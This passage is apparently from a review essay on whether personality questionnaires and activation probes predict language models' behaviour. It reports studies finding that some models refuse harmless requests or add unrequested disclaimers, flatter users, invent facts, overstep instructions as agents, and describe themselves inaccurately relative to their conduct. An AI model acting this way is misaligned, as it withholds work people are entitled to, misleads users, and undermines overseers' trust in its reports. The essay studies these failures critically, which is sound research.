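The link for implicit bias also remained, but in reverse, so a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped choices. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a prejudice strengthen it, and suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes their associations.

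The scoring may offer a simpler explanation, because it can produce a strong negative correlation even when a model's behaviour stays the same. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, which asked about opposite policies, such as sorting words without bias or going with quick intuition. The researchers adjusted the sign of the behaviour score to match the policy. Suppose a model rates the unbiased policy 5 and the intuitive one 2, but makes stereotyped choices 80 percent of the time after either version. Its behaviour fits the unbiased policy 20 percent of the time and the intuitive one 80 percent of the time, so the correlation across runs is close to −1.

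The correlation of −.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on this task looks more like such a pattern than like the effect of small changes in temperature and wording. If so, the finding is still useful, because it means the model endorses one policy and follows the other. But the 54 runs per model would then amount to little more than one comparison between two policies, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow. The positive correlations may partly have the same cause, which would also make the resemblance to the human figure of .47 less impressive, since that figure describes differences between people.

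When the researchers replaced the settings with personas describing 30 characters, the models' answers became more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of cases. But no model gained a clearly positive link that it had lacked, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

### Comparing 25 models on questions written for models

Kocielnik and colleagues add that differences between models in self-report go with differences in behaviour, so questionnaires could help people choose a model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* was not mainly designed to test this, and 11 models are few for the purpose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this more directly, with less encouraging results.

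Its author, Contreras, also wanted to answer an objection to the earlier research, that models may be able to describe themselves accurately but Big Five inventories ask them the wrong questions, about things like parties and tidiness. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

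Factor analysis of the answers produced five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were excellent by the usual internal standards, with an alpha of at least .93 for each. Each half of the runs also produced the same five factors when analysed separately.

To observe behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave the models a chance to show these tendencies, and collected five replies to each request from every model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models.

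| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

On average, a model's description of itself correlated with people's ratings of its replies at only .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. The top of that interval is just below the human benchmark of .20, which is for the correlation between a broad trait and a single behaviour. Here the questionnaire and the raters assessed the same tendencies, and each model's rating combined many replies, so a good questionnaire should have produced a much higher correlation.

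Poor ratings can't explain the whole gap. A rating's correlation with anything else can be no higher than roughly the square root of the rating's reliability. For guardedness, this limit is √.62, or .79. People and judges also broadly agreed about which models were guarded, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings at −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

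Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is about 71 percent of the highest value one could expect, √.31 or about .56. But the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was nearly unrelated to the number of words in the replies (.12) and more closely related to how often a model offered further help (.35), so the self-reports may partly reflect how much models add unasked but not how long their replies are.

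These results considerably weaken the objection about human vocabulary. The questions were about things chatbots do, the factors came from chatbots' own answers, and self-report still failed on four of the five factors. The results don't completely disprove the objection, because Contreras chose the topics himself, and questions about specific intentions did succeed in the other study, which suggests that narrower items might do better.

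He acknowledges that the rating scale could also be at fault. Some of his 300 items described a situation and offered four ways to respond. These items ranked the models in an order unrelated to their ranking on ordinary statements about the same topics (an average correlation of −.07). If two kinds of self-report disagree this much, at least one would have failed to predict behaviour, no matter how well he had measured behaviour.

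### Agreement with model judges

For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with model judges' ratings, but at only .18 with people's ratings of the same kind of replies. A developer who used only model judges, as many do because they are cheap, would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

One possible reason is that the judges are also trained assistants and may have learned much the same idea of a good assistant as the models they rate. If that idea affects both how a model describes itself and what a judge likes in a reply, the self-descriptions and the ratings will agree even where neither matches what people see. Adding more judges would not expose the problem, because they would probably have learned the same idea. Long or heavily formatted replies do not seem to explain the agreement, since the correlation remained (.67) after Contreras controlled for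 length, formatting and exclamation marks.

The evidence for this gap is weak. The difference between .53 and .18 was barely significant (p = .042), with no correction for testing five factors. The judges also rated far more replies than people did, so their averages contain less random error. But correcting for unreliability raises the figure for people only from .18 to .26, so random error probably explains only part of the difference.

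Judges and people also used different standards for verbosity. The judges' ratings correlated strongly with word count (.87). People's ratings correlated only moderately with it (.44), presumably because people don't mind a long answer to a question that needs one.

### Tests of sexism, racism and moral values

The stakes are higher when a questionnaire measures prejudice, because a developer might treat a low score as evidence that a model is safe to use. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared three established questionnaires with tasks that users might really set:

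| Questionnaire on | Task | What counted as behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| sexism | write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women | differences in stereotyped words |
| racism | recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users in ten US cities | differences in the prosperity of the areas |
| moral values | advise on everyday dilemmas | how often the advice upheld the value |

Seventeen models answered the questionnaires, and 16 followed instructions well enough for the comparison with behaviour. The correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to look more prejudiced in the task. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and kindness.

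Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would explain why a low score is uninformative, but not by itself why lower scores should go with more biased behaviour. Model size may help explain that. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but to show a bigger gap in their housing advice. A larger model is probably better at detecting offensive items, and has probably also learned more about Chicago's neighbourhoods, which gives it more stereotypes to apply. A small model that had learned nothing about them would choose almost at random and so seem fair.

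The measure of sexism in the letters is also flawed, because the researchers' list of "communal" words, which they treat as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The phrase "her talent" therefore adds a communal word to a woman's letter, while "his talent" adds none to a man's. Some of the measured sexism is just English grammar, and how much may depend on a model's writing style. The flaw affects only one of five word categories and doesn't affect the housing task, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

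The study also found that scores on the three questionnaires were related to one another much as they are in people. The correlation between sexism and racism, for instance, was .47. With 17 models, though, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant by the usual two-sided test, and the other two that the researchers checked were smaller. If the relationships are real, they show that models which reject one kind of offensive statement tend to reject another, but not that the models act accordingly.

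### Flattering descriptions and real failures

*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as orderly and chaotic. It then compared these ratings with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on the same traits to find the most similar characters. GPT-5.0 resembled Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and other helpful, ethical characters. Qwen2.5 32B resembled Macbeth and Theon Greyjoy, who betrays his adoptive family in *Game of Thrones*.

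The leading commercial models mostly rated themselves as capable, kind and well behaved. Prama and colleagues contrast these self-ratings with how such systems fail. The systems invent facts despite rating themselves as precise, flatter users, which complicates their self-ratings for kindness, and overstep instructions when acting as agents despite rating themselves as obedient. They conclude that the self-ratings are a product of training, not a neutral measurement. Competence and obedience were also among the traits that developers mentioned most often in their documents, so the self-ratings may largely reflect what developers wanted the models to be.

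Self-descriptions can be too flattering and still predict how models differ in behavior. If every model overstated its precision by the same amount, the one that claimed the most could still make the fewest mistakes. A list of failures can show that the claims are too generous, but to test whether they predict behavior, researchers have to compare how much precision each model claims with how often it fails.

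*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' questionnaire scores with their choices in 3,200 scenarios, covering 20 patterns of behaviour such as organisation, financial risk and obedience. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action. The models' choices differed from their scores by an average of 22.7 points on a 100-point scale. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, and models often reported more of this than their choices showed. But a score of 60 on a rating scale and a choice made 60 percent of the time are different quantities, so some gap would be likely even if the questionnaire ranked the models perfectly.

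### Whether there is steady behaviour to predict

A questionnaire can't predict behaviour that changes at random, so weak correlations might reflect erratic behaviour more than poor self-report. But Liu and colleagues found steady behaviour in their scenarios. When they split the scenarios in half, a model's profile on one half correlated with its profile on the other at .93 on average. The models chose between two written options, which is closer to answering a questionnaire than most of what chatbots do. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that models have no consistent tendencies for a questionnaire to measure.

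Those tendencies do depend on what the model is doing. The scenarios came in four versions, in which the model decided for itself, advised a user on everyday matters, recommended a way to do a task, or did the task. Profiles from the two kinds of advice were very similar (.89), but profiles from first-person decisions and tasks were less similar (.63). A standard questionnaire has the model describe itself, which is closest to the first version, while most users want advice or help with a task. So even an accurate self-description could be a mediocre guide to the behaviour that matters to them.

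Other measures of behaviour are less dependable. The human ratings in the study by Contreras had reliabilities of only .31 to .62 and were based on replies to just 20 requests. Choices on moral dilemmas changed completely when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. Some of the low correlations would probably rise with more requests and raters, but the negative correlation for guardedness would not become positive unless the present estimate is wrong.

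The small number of models is harder to fix. With 25 models, a correlation needs to be about .40 to be significant, and with 16, about .50. Many of the models are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. None of these studies can rule out a link as weak as the one found in people between a broad trait and a specific behaviour. A link that weak would be of little use to someone choosing between two chatbots, who would learn more by giving both the job and comparing the results.

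## Whether scores reflect something represented inside the model

Psychologists have to infer a person's traits from what the person says and does, but anyone who downloads an open language model can inspect its activations, the numbers it computes. Each layer updates the activations from the previous layer, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token. Researchers can therefore look for a trait in the activations instead of relying on the model's answers about itself.

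What they can conclude depends on the kind of evidence they find, because "the model represents extraversion" can mean at least three things.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept | It treats "talkative" and "outgoing" as related | Its activations reveal which trait new words or sentences are about |
| The model represents a character it is playing as extraverted | Playing a chatty barman, it keeps track of how chatty he is | Its activations track how extraverted new characters are, even when the topic has nothing to do with personality |
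| Such a representation causes its default answers | As an ordinary assistant, it agrees that it starts conversations because it represents the assistant as extraverted | The representation is there before the questionnaire starts, and altering it changes the answers more than other alterations of the same size do |

A model could represent the concept of extraversion, or an extraverted character, without either affecting its default score, just as an actor can play an extravert without being one.

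### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe estimates a property, such as a character's extraversion, from a weighted sum of a model's activations. To build one, researchers have the model answer in the role of many different characters, record the activations at one layer, and find the weights that best reproduce the characters' known scores. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

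Suppose a layer has only two activations, x and y, and the model has played four characters.

| Character | x | y | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Accountant | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| Teacher | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Comedian | 5 | 4 | 41 |

The formula 10 + 3x + 4y gives all four scores exactly, so the direction is (3, 4). If a fifth character produces the activations (3, 5), the probe predicts a score of 39. The researchers can then check this prediction against the character's actual score.

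Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is working on its answer. If the activations are (2, 1), the probe reads 20. Adding 0.4 × (3, 4) changes them to (3.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 30. The experiment tests whether the model now agrees more strongly that it starts conversations. The higher reading isn't a finding, because the arithmetic guarantees it.

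A careful researcher also adds a vector of the same length in another direction. Adding 0.4 × (4, −3) gives (3.6, −0.2), and the probe still reads 20. If this changes the model's answers just as much, the disturbance itself is probably responsible, rather than anything to do with extraversion.

Steering shows what a representation can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Alcohol makes many people more talkative, but it doesn't explain why some people are talkative when sober. To test what the representation normally does, researchers can hold the probe's reading at one value whatever the model is doing. If the model's default answers depend on the representation, they should then change.

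### Recognising what an item is about

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for the concepts of the five traits inside language models. They showed post-trained models the 60 statements of the BFI-2 and asked which trait each statement was about. They also trained a probe at every layer to identify the trait from the activations, and tested it on statements left out of its training. In every model, the probes' accuracy rose steeply and was high by about a fifth of the way through the layers. Models with 2 or 3 billion parameters did about as well as those with 7 or 8 billion.

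This is good evidence that the models represent which trait a statement is about, but not that they represent how much of the trait anyone has. The probe has to give the same label to a statement about being outgoing and one about being quiet, because both belong to extraversion.

The researchers then looked for individual neurons that responded most strongly to statements about one trait. In Llama 3 8B, these were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, and different traits mostly had different neurons. But with hundreds of thousands of neurons and only 12 statements per trait, many neurons would look selective by chance. Changing the neurons is a better test of whether they affect the model's answers.

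For each trait, Harada and Hamada took the 30 percent of neurons most selective for it. They turned these up to about the highest values the neurons had reached on statements about that trait, and turned down the neurons for the statement's real trait. For some traits, the probe's prediction then switched to the intended trait more than 80 percent of the time. The model's written answer switched only about half the time at best. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" (the BFI-2's name for neuroticism) often produced "extraversion" instead. When the researchers changed only layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, the written answer almost never switched to the intended trait.

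Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract the change. The comparison also favours the probe, which reads activations at the same layer where the researchers have just altered them. The written answer also depends on parts of the model they left alone. A large change in a probe's reading therefore doesn't by itself show that the representation has much effect on what the model writes.

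### Representing a character

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) studied traits rather than the topics of individual items. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain every answer. They used the answers to score each character on the five traits, and the explanations as a description of the character.

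They then put each description in the prompt and gave the model ten requests, ranging from describing a difficult decision, which invites personality, to naming the primary colours, which hardly does. They recorded the activations at every layer, averaged them across characters with the same score on a trait, and fitted a direction to the averages.

A good fit is weak evidence here. Ten items answered from 1 to 5 can produce only 41 different totals, so there were at most 41 averages per trait, while each layer of this model has 8,192 activations. With one weight per activation and so few data points, some formula will usually fit any set of scores exactly, even random ones. The directions therefore need to be tested on something they were not fitted to.

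Frising and Balcells tested this by telling the model to answer in keeping with a single adjective. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low scores on each trait, especially in the middle and later layers. This strengthens the evidence that the model represents the concepts, including which end of a trait a word belongs to. It is weaker evidence that the model was tracking a character, because the adjective was in the prompt and the probe may have detected only that word.

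Llama also produced the characters' scores by answering for them, so a direction that predicts those scores predicts how Llama rates the characters. The researchers took the characters from an online quiz that has its own validated profiles, and comparing Llama's scores with those profiles would have provided an independent check.

The five directions were nearly at right angles to one another, and Frising and Balcells take this as a sign that the model represents the traits separately. But noisy fits would give the same result, because two random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. When they fitted directions for a single trait to different parts of the text, the directions were reasonably similar, which is more convincing evidence. Other researchers have found fewer dimensions, for example in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model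 via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which is subtitled "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits".

### What steering changed in Llama

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. When the prompt assigned it no character, steering along the extraversion direction moved its choices from mostly introverted to mostly extraverted. The choices changed in jumps because the model had to pick whole statements. Half of the statements were not in the questionnaire used to find the direction, so the effect was not limited to that questionnaire's wording.

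The most reliable direction came from the average activations over the whole prompt, which included the character's description. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt, or from the pattern that varied most between characters, failed. These failures serve as a rough control because they show that not every change of this kind makes the model choose extraverted statements, but they don't replace a test with random directions of equal length.

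This is the study's most relevant result for default answers because the model was not playing a character. It shows that the direction can affect the model's answers about itself, but not that it normally does.

Steering also had no visible effect when the prompt described an extraverted person, at any strength the researchers tried, including strengths that had made the model choose introverted statements. Stronger steering turned the output into gibberish. Replies to open-ended requests barely changed either, though Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the replies, without a numerical measure. They point out that a request to deal with an unhappy customer may override steering as a character description does. As with persona prompts, the questionnaire answers were easier to change than the behaviour.

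Their method builds on *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic looked for directions linked to a few undesirable traits, such as flattering users, inventing facts and being "evil". A second model judged how strongly each reply showed the trait. Developers can use such directions to detect changes in a model's character and counteract them. The work connects activations with behaviour more directly than a questionnaire does, but it doesn't show that the same directions produce a model's Big Five score. Flattery may also be easier to judge from a single reply than extraversion.

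### Scoring the assistant without a questionnaire

If a direction for extraversion exists, researchers could measure where the assistant lies on it and skip the questionnaire. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a way to do this. A model answers the same questions under three prompts, one that encourages a trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. The researchers average the activations for each prompt and work out how far the neutral average lies along the line from the low extreme to the high one:

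c = (neutral − low) · (high − low) / |high − low|²

The dot means multiplying matching activations and adding the results. GPT-4.1-mini rates the replies at the two extremes from 0 to 100, and the model's score is

low rating + c × (high rating − low rating)

For example, the two-activation model might average (1, 1) under the introverted prompt, (4, 5) under the extraverted one and (3, 2) under the neutral one. Then c is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/25, or 0.4. If the judge rates the extremes at 10 and 90, the score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. The neutral average lies two units along the line from the introverted average and one unit to the side, and the method ignores the sideways part. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the score if a trait doesn't follow a straight line.

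They compared the method with two questionnaires and with rated open-ended replies, using ten versions of the wording for each. The table shows the average extraversion score for each of two models, followed by the standard deviation across versions.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
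| Rated open-ended replies | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

The activation scores varied least for every trait, although for agreeableness the rated replies were often nearly as steady. This is an advantage in a repeatable measure, but the methods disagree about the scores themselves. Qwen scores on the extraverted side of 50 on the longer questionnaire and on the introverted side when measured from its activations. The smaller spread doesn't show which score is right.

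Ma and colleagues object that questionnaires confuse a role the model is playing with its lasting dispositions. Their measure only partly avoids this, because both ends of its scale come from prompts that tell the model to play a role. The score measures how closely the model's neutral replies resemble the two roles. To show that this resemblance causes the questionnaire answers, the researchers would have had to alter the resemblance and ask the questions again. They would also need to test which method best predicts the model's behaviour on a separate task.

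### Whether self-ratings follow internal states

Asking a question changes the activations that a researcher wants to learn about, just as asking someone whether they are relaxed can make them less so. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured this effect in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied four passing states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) rather than personality traits. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate branch of the conversation, to rate a state from 0 to 9. They then discarded the question and answer so that neither could affect later turns.

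The researchers built the probes from replies that each model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. To check that the probes were connected to behaviour, they steered a model along a probe's direction. A second model then usually identified which of two replies was, for example, happier (median accuracy 82 percent).

They then compared the ratings with the probe's output at three points. A value of 1 in the table would mean that the rating rises by one standard deviation when the probe's output rises by one standard deviation.

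| Where they read the probe | Link with the rating, range over the four states |
|---|---|
| During the reply before the rating question | .02 to .11 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | .09 to .33 |
| At the start of the reply to an ordinary message instead | −.02 to .04 |

The ratings tracked the activations after the question much better than those before it, though a person asking the question would want to know about the earlier ones. Even the stronger link is hard to interpret, because the model is about to write the rating at that point. Its activations must therefore contain information about the number, and the probe may pick up some of it. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for all three fell.

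The rating question moved the probe reading by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the disturbance comes from being asked for a rating in general, not specifically about feelings.

Steering changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, which supports the idea that models use these directions when they choose a number. However, when the researchers compared these effects with those of 20 random directions in two of the models, only four of the eight probe effects were larger than all the random ones.

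A useful self-rating of a state should also follow the probe for that state more closely than the probes for the other three. This happened in 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, compared with 8 expected by chance. By a finer measure, the average match was better than chance but weak. Models' ratings of themselves were almost as closely related to their ratings of the user (.27 to .38) as to their ratings of "the assistant" (.31 to .44). In larger models, ratings of self and user were somewhat more distinct, but self-ratings did not follow the right probe any better.

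The study used fairly small models in compressed form, with a single wording of each question. A trait should also be steadier than a mood, so the disturbance might affect personality items less. But the same problem could affect any study that reads activations while a model fills in a questionnaire. Martorell and Bianchi also cite a study in which emotion probes tracked the feelings of any character in a text, not only the model's. A high reading on an extraversion probe could likewise reflect the extraversion of the assistant, the user or someone they are discussing.

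They also cite *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of language models' default persona by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, as evidence that internal representations drift during a conversation. If so, questionnaire scores from the start of a conversation may no longer describe the model's character by the twentieth message.

### When the answer takes shape

Fu and colleagues tracked the answer as it formed rather than looking for a trait. They used six open models, each with its weights stored at four levels of precision, which made 24 versions. Companies often compress a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 so that it can run on cheaper hardware, and 2 bits is an extreme case.

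ENFJ was the most common type at every precision. Three models scored as ENFJ in all four versions, and the other three switched between ENFJ and ENTJ in no consistent direction. Mistral-Small 24B scored as ENFJ only at 2 bits, and Qwen 2.5 14B scored as ENTJ only at full precision.

Compression had a larger effect when Fu and colleagues asked for a particular type. Llama 3.1 8B matched 7 of the 16 requested types at full precision, 9 and 8 in its two 4-bit versions, and 5 at 2 bits. At full precision, all nine misses moved towards ENFJ, for example from ISTJ to INTJ. The researchers suggest that the model has a built-in tendency towards ENFJ that the prompt can't easily override. This tendency could come from the warm manner that post-training gives assistants or from a habit of agreeing.

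At full precision, the largest models scored as ENFJ whatever type the prompt asked for, while their compressed versions were more likely to follow the prompt. Fu and colleagues describe the full-precision models as robust, but these models may not have received the persona descriptions. The same may be true of Mistral, which stayed an ESFJ under every persona prompt.

To track how the answer forms, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the seven options, as if the model had to answer at that layer. They measured how spread out the probabilities were using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 1.95 when all seven options are equally likely and 0.50 when one has a probability of .90 and the others share the rest equally. They also measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

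In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probabilities stayed spread across the options until about layer 21, then concentrated on one. The other models showed a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues conclude that personality judgements emerge in the upper layers, and compare this with how people gradually form a view of themselves.

The answer format alone could explain this pattern. A model has to choose a letter by its last layer, so its preference for one letter must become clear at some point, whatever the question is and even if it always answers B. The researchers averaged over personality questions only, so the curve doesn't show whether the pattern is specific to describing oneself or occurs with multiple-choice questions in general. One could find out by using the same seven letters for geography questions, or by telling the model to answer C. If the curves look the same, the late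 sharpening is due to the answer format.

An early layer may also hold relevant information even when the method shows uncertainty about the letter there. The method shows what the activations would produce if they went straight to the output, but early layers may hold information in a form that later layers still have to convert. Harada and Hamada could tell which trait an item was about from early layers of a closely related model, long before the stage where Fu and colleagues found a clear choice of letter. The two results are consistent if the model first identifies what the item is about and only later picks an option.

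Describing an ENFJ in the prompt made the model's answers more decisive, and describing an ISTP made them less decisive. Fu and colleagues think this happened because the descriptions matched or conflicted with the model's underlying personality. But a description that points towards answers a model already tends to give should make those answers more decisive whatever the cause of that tendency, including a habit of agreeing.

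Fu and colleagues also changed how the model chose its answer by multiplying an earlier layer's log probabilities by a weight from 5 to 40 and adding them to the last layer's. With larger weights, Llama's type changed several times. Very slight preferences in the earlier layer can have a large effect under this method, so these changes need not mean that the model's personality is unstable. Suppose the last layer favours A over B by 70 to 30 and the earlier layer favours B by 52 to 48. With a weight of 10, the answer is still A, but with a weight of 15 it is B. The experiment shows that the early layers would give different answers, but a model in normal use does not choose its answers this way. They also note that their measures do not support a causal interpretation.

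### An experiment that could link scores, activations and behaviour

Only the first of the three claims has good support. Probes can recognise which trait a new statement is about and which end of a trait an adjective belongs to. There is some evidence that models also represent the characters they play, because directions found in characters' activations can shift a model's choices, but researchers have not clearly distinguished representing a character from responding to the words in its description. The claim that such a representation produces the default score is mostly untested. Steering can change default answers, but nobody in these studies held a trait direction constant to see whether the usual score disappeared.

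*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) addresses part of the problem by testing whether steering can change self-reports and behaviour on a separate task together. A fuller experiment could use one open model and one narrow trait, such as how readily the model gives in when a user disagrees. Unlike extraversion, this trait corresponds to an obvious chatbot behaviour.

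The researchers would first have the model write ordinary replies as 200 characters who differ in how easily they give way, and people would rate the replies. They would then delete the character descriptions, so that the probe could not rely on them, pass the replies through the model again and record the activations. They would fit a direction to half of the characters and test it on the other half.

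Next they would prepare several hundred ordinary conversations with no assigned character and record the probe reading before asking anything. Each conversation would then continue in two separate copies. In one, the model would answer a questionnaire item about giving way, with new wording and balanced keying. In the other, a user would insist on something false. Keeping the copies separate would prevent the questionnaire from influencing the behaviour. If the probe reading predicted both the questionnaire answer and the model's response to the user, it would connect all three measurements.

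The default assistant might vary too little for that comparison to work, so the researchers would also have to move the activations up and down the direction in both copies, then hold them at the average position of the 200 characters. If the assistant's position on the direction explains an unusually high score, holding it at the average should bring the score closer to the characters' average. They would repeat everything with random directions of the same length and with directions for other traits. They would also ask the same items about the user, and include some arithmetic questions to check that the model still worked normally.

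| What changes when they alter the direction | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Answers about itself and its behaviour, but not answers about the user | The default score reflects a representation of the assistant that also affects what it does |
| Answers about itself and about the user, by similar amounts | The model uses a general concept to judge anyone |
| Answers about itself, but not its behaviour | The representation matters mainly for filling in questionnaires |
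| The same things, and by as much, as with random directions | The intervention disturbs the model in a way that has little to do with the trait |

If nothing changed, the trait might still be represented elsewhere in the model. Frising and Balcells suggest that a trait may occupy several directions at once or relate nonlinearly to the activations. Researchers would therefore need to try a more flexible probe before concluding that no such representation underlies the default score.
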